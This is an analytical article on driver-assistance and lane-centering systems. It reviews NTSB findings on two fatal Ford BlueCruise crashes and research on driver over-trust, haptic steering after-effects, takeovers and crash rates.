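The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit for driving in Texas. This may be why he had stopped, but investigators could not establish the reason. A woman driving ahead of the Ford saw the Honda and changed lanes in time to miss it. The Ford hit it without braking or swerving. The Honda overturned, and its driver died.

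The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. The Ford driver told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. He said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, but according to the car's gaze records, he was mostly looking at the central screen.

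The car could not make up for his inattention. It was going too fast for the adaptive cruise control to respond to the stationary Honda, and the automatic emergency braking never activated. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems based on radar and a camera to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at such speeds at night.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through roadworks with a 45 mph speed limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help.

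The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius. Again, neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered away. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, whose driver was getting out. Both men died. The Ford driver told police that her car had been in "auto drive" and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph.

She also said she had been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood serum. Investigators divided this by 1.2 to get a whole-blood figure of 0.105. They then added back the alcohol her body would have broken down since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 an hour, and estimated that her level at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. Another test found the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody had recorded when the sample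 was taken, so it is unclear whether the drug was affecting her when she crashed.

She had less time to react than the driver in San Antonio. The road curved, and the Elantra was in view for at least 524 feet, or about 5 seconds at her speed. At the speed limit she would have had almost 8 seconds. A third car, a Hyundai Genesis, had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before and may have blocked her view for part of that time. The Ford's sensors registered the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence rating of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5.

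### Whether overreliance explains the crashes

On March 31, 2026, the NTSB (2026) announced that overreliance on BlueCruise had contributed to both crashes. Its reports describe each driver's distraction as "stemming from" overreliance. One could object that "overreliance" is only a label investigators apply after a crash.

The NTSB's definition partly supports the objection. The NTSB says that drivers over-rely on automation when they use it without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. By this definition, almost any driver who fails to notice an obstacle while the automation is on has over-relied on it. The NTSB had also found over-reliance in all its earlier investigations of partial automation, so the finding does little to explain why one particular driver crashed.

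However, the NTSB does not blame overreliance for every crash of a car with such a system. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

To make "overreliance" a more informative term, investigators would have to show that the driver behaved differently because the automation was on. The San Antonio records provide some evidence of this. The driver received two warnings in the last half minute, each after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds straight. A car at 75 mph covers about 550 feet in that time. Few people could steer that far without looking, twice in half a minute, and stay in their lane, but he could look away for so long because the car was steering.

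It is less clear whether he over-trusted the car. Those two were the only audible warnings about his gaze in a trip of about 25 minutes, which suggests that he started taking very long looks at the screen only while searching for the charging station. This record wouldn't show shorter looks, so he may have been inattentive earlier as well. The NTSB treats his understanding of the system's limits as a sign of overreliance. It could equally mean that he knew he had to watch the road and had a lapse. But nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that he knew about the 65 mph cut-off.

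The evidence for overreliance is much weaker in the Philadelphia crash. Investigators never interviewed the driver and could not establish whether she was familiar with BlueCruise, yet they state elsewhere in the report that lack of familiarity was not a factor in either crash. They inferred overreliance from a warning 26 seconds before impact and from the apparent position of her phone at the top of the steering wheel. She may have held it there to hide it from the camera or to keep the road in view.

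Her behaviour before she switched on BlueCruise also counts against the NTSB's explanation. The car recorded her eyes as off the road at three moments between 113 and 106 seconds before the crash, at about 77 mph. BlueCruise was off or on standby each time, and hands-free driving began 86 seconds before the crash. She was already speeding and looking away when lane centering was not steering for her, although adaptive cruise control may have been on.

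Alcohol and speed could have caused this crash without any overreliance, and the NTSB lists impairment first in its statement of the probable cause. Alcohol and over-trust can also occur together. Some of the Tesla users whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed expected Autopilot to protect them when they were impaired. A drunk driver who switched on BlueCruise for that reason would be over-trusting it badly, but there is no evidence of why this driver switched it on.

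What the San Antonio driver did can therefore fairly be called overreliance, though this reveals little about what he believed. In the Philadelphia crash, overreliance is mostly conjecture. Most of the NTSB's recommendations do not depend on knowing whether the drivers trusted the system too much. For example, a camera that can detect a phone in front of the driver's face is useful whether the driver is complacent, drunk or both.

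### Ford's response

Ford pointed out that one of the two Mach-E drivers was impaired by alcohol, Shepardson reported for Reuters, and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" as it developed its systems. NHTSA said it would also review the recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

Ford's point about alcohol applies only to Philadelphia. In San Antonio, police found no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking.

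Ford had already defended the cars' failure to brake in its discussions with investigators. It said that at long range the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle, and that braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. It considers its approach consistent with the rest of the industry. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it is also a strong reason to tell drivers plainly that the car may not stop for a stationary vehicle at motorway speed.

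### What reduces over-trust

One way to tell them is to display the system's limits while the car is moving. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a display that indicated how close the automation was to giving up. On a bend, lane centering may stop working when the sideways acceleration becomes too great. The car can predict this from its speed, v, and the bend's radius, R, which it can look up on a map:

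$$a = \frac{v^2}{R}$$

Suppose lane centering can handle lateral acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared and the car is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second. A bend with a radius of 250 metres requires 2.5 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit. A radius of 200 metres requires 3.1, which exceeds the limit, so the display can warn the driver before the car reaches the bend.

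Forty people aged 39 to 65 drove a simulator several times over three weeks. Some had this display, plus sounds and vibration and stiffness in the steering wheel, while the others had an ordinary visual display. The automation sometimes stopped working on bends, in fog, in traffic jams and where the lane markings had worn away.

The fuller display improved people's knowledge of the automation's limits. In some of these situations, it also helped them direct their attention more appropriately and made them more aware of which functions were on. However, better knowledge did not necessarily lead to better driving when the automation stopped. In earlier studies that Monsaingeon and colleagues cite, displays that showed the automation's uncertainty with pulsing lights or changing colours did help drivers anticipate its limits and take over faster.

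The display also increased trust, as its designers intended. This is an improvement only if drivers trust the automation more where it is reliable and less where it is not. All the participants already had a positive attitude to automation, so many may not have needed to trust it more. An extra display can also draw the driver's eyes away from the road.

More fundamentally, a car can warn only of difficulties it can foresee. It can look up a sharp bend on a map, but the Ford in Philadelphia did not register the stopped Elantra until 0.4 seconds before hitting it. A display could still have shown a permanent limitation, such as the cruise control's inability to respond to stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Neither Monsaingeon and colleagues nor the NTSB tested such a display.

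Advertising may also encourage over-trust. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, two-thirds said that advertising overstates what driver assistance can do, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). The brake manufacturer Brembo paid for the survey, which collected expert opinion and did not measure what drivers believe.

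Drivers might also trust a system less if they could feel its imperfections. The NTSB suggests that steering assistance which follows the lane a little loosely, and gives way easily when the driver steers, discourages overreliance, though only if the driver's hands are on the wheel. Evidence from Full Self-Driving Beta is consistent with this. Its users were more alert because they were waiting for the car to make a mistake, but many found this tiring or stressful.

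Manufacturers can make over-trust less dangerous by restricting what the car will do. Ford already limits hands-free driving to roads it has approved, so drivers do not have to judge which roads are suitable. But BlueCruise, its hands-free system, did not require drivers to use the cruise control that follows speed limits, and even that cruise control let them set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. That margin would have allowed 65 mph in the Philadelphia roadworks. The NTSB wants Ford to consider what the sensors can handle and how complicated the road is when setting the margin.

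## What happens when the assistance errs or stops

Relying on steering assistance does little harm while the system works, but it becomes dangerous when the system steers wrongly, misses an obstacle or switches off, and the driver has to correct the steering or take over at short notice.

### A simulated failure in a bend

Wang and colleagues simulated such a failure with the three virtual drivers described earlier. The guidance torque dropped to zero after 70 seconds, in a bend. Each driver kept steering for one second as if the guidance were still there, then switched to manual steering.

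High reliance now produced the largest errors for all three drivers, although it had kept the slowest driver closest to the lane centre before. Wang and colleagues suggest that real drivers might balance these effects when deciding how much to rely on guidance, and that inattentive drivers might prefer to rely on it more.

The earlier worked example helps to explain the result. On that bend, the wheel needs about 2.06 newton metres to stay at its angle, and the guidance supplies 0.6. A low-reliance driver subtracts the guidance torque from their own and applies 1.4. When the guidance stops, this driver has nothing to subtract, so their torque rises to 2.0 almost as fast as the arm muscles can act. A high-reliance driver applies 1.0 both before and after the failure, which is about half of what the bend requires.

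The wheel then starts to swing back towards the centre. If the car went straight on for the whole second, it would end up about a metre off its line. The real error would be smaller, because the wheel takes time to turn back and the driver's reflexes resist the movement.

The drivers in this study were simulated, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a longer time delay is a crude substitute for inattention. They also gave all three drivers the same one second to respond to the failure. A driver looking at a phone might need much longer, so the simulations may understate the downside of high reliance for inattentive drivers, who gain the most from it.

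### De Winter and Dodou's critique

In *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* (2011), de Winter and Dodou argued that experiments on haptic guidance concentrated too much on routine driving, where guidance made drivers more accurate and reduced their workload. They thought that safety depends more on what drivers do when the guidance is wrong or disappears, which few researchers had studied.

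One of their concerns was confusion over whether the driver or the system is in charge. Drivers with haptic guidance feel a force of varying strength and have to judge whether to follow or resist it, for example when there is an obstacle in the lane.

De Winter and Dodou also hypothesized that over-reliance would be worse with haptic guidance than with full automation, because guidance encourages drivers to give way to the wheel, whereas full automation leaves them with the clear task of monitoring. The Autopilot and Pilot Assist trials give reason to doubt this, since many drivers neglected the monitoring even though it was clearly their job.

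Their main evidence comes from research on how people learn movements. In one experiment, people reached for a target while a robotic device pushed their hand sideways. With practice, they learned to push back just enough to move in a straight line. When the experimenters unexpectedly switched the force off, people's hands curved in the opposite direction, which is called an after-effect.

Another experiment tested whether help during practice impairs later performance. People learned to move a lever to a position they could not see. For one group, a block stopped the lever in the right place on 83% of practice attempts. For the other group, the experimenters reduced the use of the block from 50% of attempts at first to 16% by the end. Without the block, the group that had received more help made larger errors, especially after a night's sleep. De Winter and Dodou worry that drivers who always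 have guidance could similarly lose the skill of steering by eye.

These experiments are better evidence for brief after-effects than for a lasting loss of driving skill. Most drivers have steered for years before they first use guidance, and they can see the road. The participants who used the lever were learning a new movement without seeing it, and they could not override the block.

De Winter and Dodou recommend helping drivers only when they stray too far. They cite a simulator experiment with unlicensed learners, in which the seat vibrated for some learners when the car was more than 50 centimetres from the lane centre and for others when it was closer. Those who felt the vibration only when they strayed kept to their lane better, both during practice and afterwards without it. De Winter and Dodou note that this was not haptic guidance, because the vibration did not act on the steering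 wheel.

### Continuous guidance and lane-edge guidance

In *The effect of haptic support systems on driver performance*, Petermeijer, Abbink and colleagues (2015) surveyed 70 studies and found that haptic guidance generally improved driving but could cause after-effects. They cite an experiment that demonstrated a trade-off between the two.

In that experiment, 32 people drove a simulator at a fixed 100 kilometres per hour in a lane 3.6 metres wide. Each drove once without guidance and once with each of four guidance systems. Two systems were continuous, one twice as strong as the other. The other two provided lane-edge guidance, which acted only when the car was heading more than 50 centimetres from the lane centre. One stopped as soon as the car was back within that limit, while the other continued until the car was within 10 centimetres of the centre.

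Towards the end of each drive, the guidance switched off without warning about 1.5 seconds before a right-hand bend. Participants knew that it might fail, but not when. The table compares the car's maximum distance from the lane centre, averaged across drivers, in this bend and in an identical one earlier in the drive.

| Guidance | Earlier bend, guidance working (centimetres) | Later bend, guidance off (centimetres) |
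|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 46 |
| Lane-edge, stops at 50 centimetres | 42 | 46 |
| Lane-edge, continues to 10 centimetres | 37 | 48 |
| Continuous | 34 | 56 |
| Continuous, double strength | 27 | 68 |

Drivers with the strongest guidance stayed closest to the centre while it worked but strayed furthest after it failed. They were the only group to stray significantly further than drivers who had no guidance.

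When the continuous guidance failed, the direction in which drivers strayed depended partly on how they had been using it. Those who applied more torque just before the failure tended to go further towards the inside of the bend, with correlations of 0.58 for normal guidance and 0.54 for strong guidance. This resembles the arm experiment, in which people kept pushing against a force after it had stopped. Drivers who had been letting the wheel move would tend to drift towards the outside of the bend, as the Tokyo model predicts.

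Continuous guidance also raised steering effort in this experiment. Average driver torque was 0.64 newton metres without guidance, 0.85 with normal guidance and 0.93 with strong guidance. Effort varied widely between drivers under strong guidance, because some resisted it while others almost let go of the wheel.

Lane-edge guidance caused no detectable after-effects, probably because drivers were already doing most of the steering. With the simpler version, the car was beyond the limit only 2.8% of the time. However, drivers kept to the lane centre less accurately with lane-edge guidance than with continuous guidance. With the simpler version, they also responded more slowly to a second task and were less satisfied than with normal continuous guidance.

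The after-effects were brief and fairly small. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 90 centimetres to spare on each side, so a deviation of 68 centimetres keeps it inside the lines. The experimenters concluded that the after-effects were less dangerous than driving without continuous guidance. They noted that drivers' shortest time to crossing a line averaged 3.7 seconds after the strong guidance failed, compared with 2.4 seconds in manual driving.

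But that compares the worst moment in 14 seconds with the worst in about six and a half minutes. On the same bend, drivers without guidance came within an average of 5.2 seconds of crossing a line at their closest. The bend was also gentle, with a radius of 750 metres, and a sharper one would leave less room for error.

After-effects can also follow periods when the car does all the driving. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) note that simulator studies have found poorer manual driving, delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after automation.

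### The Volvo test-track study

Drivers can feel guidance torque disappear, but they may get no such cue when the car fails to detect an obstacle. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars, 2018) describes three test-track experiments on this problem with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses two of these experiments, with 76 drivers, in more detail.

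Each of the 76 participants spent half an hour supervising a Volvo XC90 as it followed another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour. A second driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The car ahead then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or a car-shaped balloon about 60 metres away. The participants had about 3 seconds to avoid it. The Volvo did not brake, steer away or warn them.

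The researchers had told participants beforehand that they had to supervise the car and might need to intervene, for example if there was an object in the lane. Sixty of them had received detailed classroom training. During the drive, they also got reminders if they looked away too long or too often.

Nevertheless, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it.

| Group | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
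|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Faced the balloon car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Faced the garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

The hands-on requirement did not help. In the experiment that compared the two rules directly, drivers who had to hold the wheel typically began steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and those who did not have to typically began 1.6 seconds before. This difference could easily be due to chance. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered.

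Drivers hit the balloon car as often as the garbage bag, so the crashes probably didn't happen because drivers thought the bag was harmless to run over. They were also not distracted at the last moment, unlike the driver in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers must also understand that they need to act, and that looking at a danger with their hands on the wheel does not guarantee that they will understand it.

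Everyone who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, and 95% said they had expected the car to act. However, they gave these ratings after crashing, when they had an obvious reason to say that the car should have avoided the obstacle.

An analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the road when they needed to respond, but may not have been following the traffic closely enough to predict what would happen.

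Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on looming, the growth of an object's image as the observer approaches. Drivers who expect the car to act may let the image grow larger before they act themselves. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, found that drivers began their first manoeuvre later in hands-off driving than in manual driving, and with less time left before a collision. This fits the explanation, though slower hand movements could also have contributed to the delay.

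None of the 76 Volvo participants drove manually, so it is unclear how many would have hit the obstacle without automation. They were also on a test track with a researcher in the car, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm.

Holding the wheel may still help when the car steers wrongly. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver's arms might resist a sudden false turn by reflex. They also cite an experiment in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers intervened more successfully if the car had required them to hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to watch the road.

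### Takeovers on public roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, University of South Florida, November 2026) describes the newest field evidence, a set of 16,446 takeovers recorded from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after the assistance switched off. The car's factory system was in control in about two-thirds of the clips, and the rest involved openpilot, a system that owners add to their cars.

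About 60% of these takeovers were routine, with drivers turning, changing lanes, or stopping for a traffic light or stop sign. Wang and Zhou excluded these and some unclear cases, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which drivers stayed in their lane or kept following another vehicle.

Drivers braked or steered in most of the 6,206 disengagements. In 65.6% of those cases, they began to do so before the assistance switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake is a common way to switch the system off. Drivers' own actions therefore often trigger the disengagement, and the 65.6% figure is not evidence that they responded early to danger.

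Drivers sometimes switch off the assistance by accident. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver says it can be hard to avoid switching Autopilot off while trying to get the car to detect their hands on the wheel.

Wang and Zhou also studied whether the danger eased once drivers had taken over. They measured it by time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

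This sounds alarming, but it would happen in every case if both vehicles simply held their speed, because the gap would keep shrinking. Braking helps only once it is strong enough. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the vehicle ahead, time to collision changes at the rate:

$$\frac{d(\text{TTC})}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 6 seconds. If the driver decelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared relative to the vehicle ahead, time to collision initially changes at a rate of −0.4 seconds per second, so it is still falling despite the braking. At 2 metres per second squared, the rate is +1.4, so time to collision rises and the danger starts to ease.

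In takeovers with braking, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the 2,031 conflicts had eased within five seconds. Counting only crashes in which the assistance was still on at impact would therefore miss some that began under its control. But the recordings cannot show whether taking over helped or made things worse, because nobody knows what the assistance would have done if it had stayed on.

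Nearly all of these measures concern braking, so they are much less informative about steering errors. Once drivers started to steer, they usually kept correcting for several seconds, whereas they braked in a short burst. Wang and Zhou also had reviewers label 749 takeovers that showed signs of danger. The most common label was rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, at 43%, followed by sharp bends at 16%, changes in the road layout at 9% and faint lane lines at 8%, with some overlap. Lane centering may work poorly on sharp bends, changed layouts and faint lines, but these labels describe the road and do not establish that the system steered badly.

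### Drivers who use up the extra margin

Better lane keeping gives drivers a larger safety margin, which they may use to go faster. Most experiments on haptic guidance could not detect this because they fixed the speed. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, let 24 people choose their speed in a simulator. The road had cones along both sides and was 2.2 metres wide, which left 20 centimetres on each side of the car. Melman and colleagues asked people to drive as they normally would and hit as few cones as possible.

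One study compared manual driving with continuous guidance and two alternatives meant to discourage speeding. The first alternative matched continuous guidance up to 125 kilometres per hour, then faded to nothing at 130. The second, lane-edge guidance, acted when the car was about to hit a cone.

| Guidance | Average speed (km/h) | Time above 125 km/h (%) | Time outside the lane (%) | Workload score |
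|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105.7 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 47.8 |
| Continuous | 113.3 | 23.8 | 3.4 | 32.8 |
| Continuous, fading at high speed | 106.4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| Lane-edge | 108.3 | 13.4 | 3.9 | 42.2 |

People drove more than 7 kilometres per hour faster with continuous guidance than in manual driving. With fading or lane-edge guidance, they did not drive significantly faster than in manual driving, and they still spent much less time outside the lane. The evidence for avoiding the speed increase is stronger for fading guidance, because average speed with lane-edge guidance was also not significantly lower than with continuous guidance.

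The fading version worked mainly by deterring people from driving fast. Fourteen of the 24 people never reached the speed at which the guidance began to fade, so for them it was physically the same as continuous guidance. But they knew about the limit, because the experimenters had explained it and had everyone drive beyond it in training. A car owner who had never noticed the fading would have no reason to slow down.

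With continuous guidance, people drove faster than they did manually, at 113.3 kilometres per hour instead of 105.7, but still kept to the lane better. If the guidance fails, they lose the gain in accuracy while still travelling at the higher speed, which adds about 15% to the energy of a crash.

In a sharp bend at the end of the road, the two largest errors, 1.4 and 0.6 metres, both came from drivers with continuous guidance who entered the bend fast, one of them at 135 kilometres per hour. The guidance was working, but no car could take the bend at more than about 125 kilometres per hour. On average, though, lane keeping in the bend did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

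Drivers may not speed up in the same way on ordinary roads. The simulated lane was unusually narrow, which made the benefit of guidance very noticeable, and participants had no speed limit. An earlier experiment that Melman and colleagues cite found no effect on speed, but it compared separate groups of drivers, so it may have missed one.

### Crash rates with partial automation

American researchers have found little evidence that cars with partial automation crash less often, as they should if it makes driving safer overall. One example is the IIHS finding mentioned earlier, from *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), which was based on BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017 and Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019.

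A 2021 insurance study of the same vehicles could not separate crashes on motorways from those on residential streets, where drivers probably had the automation off. According to Automotive Dive, the later study used police reports to tell them apart. It covered only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the kinds that partial automation might prevent.

BMWs with partial automation crashed no less often than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had lower crash rates on motorways, but their rates were lower by a similar amount on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. The difference was largest in the dark, and some Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. The headlights, or differences between the owners, may therefore explain the lower crash rates.

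David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is a convenience "like power windows or heated seats" and not a safety technology.

Harkey's conclusion is reasonable for these vehicles, but the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. If owners used the feature for 30% of their motorway miles, and it prevented half the crashes that would otherwise happen then, equipped cars would have only 15% fewer motorway crashes, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of better headlights. A modest harm would be just as hard to detect. The cars are also old, so the result may not apply to current systems with better sensors and driver monitoring.

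Tesla has for years published figures in which its cars travel further between crashes with Autopilot on than off. These comparisons can mislead because drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile.

Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million miles on other roads, whether or not the assistance is on. If drivers use the assistance only on motorways, assisted driving has one crash per million miles. If they divide their manual miles equally between the two kinds of road, manual driving has two. The assistance would appear to halve the crash rate even though it prevented no crashes.
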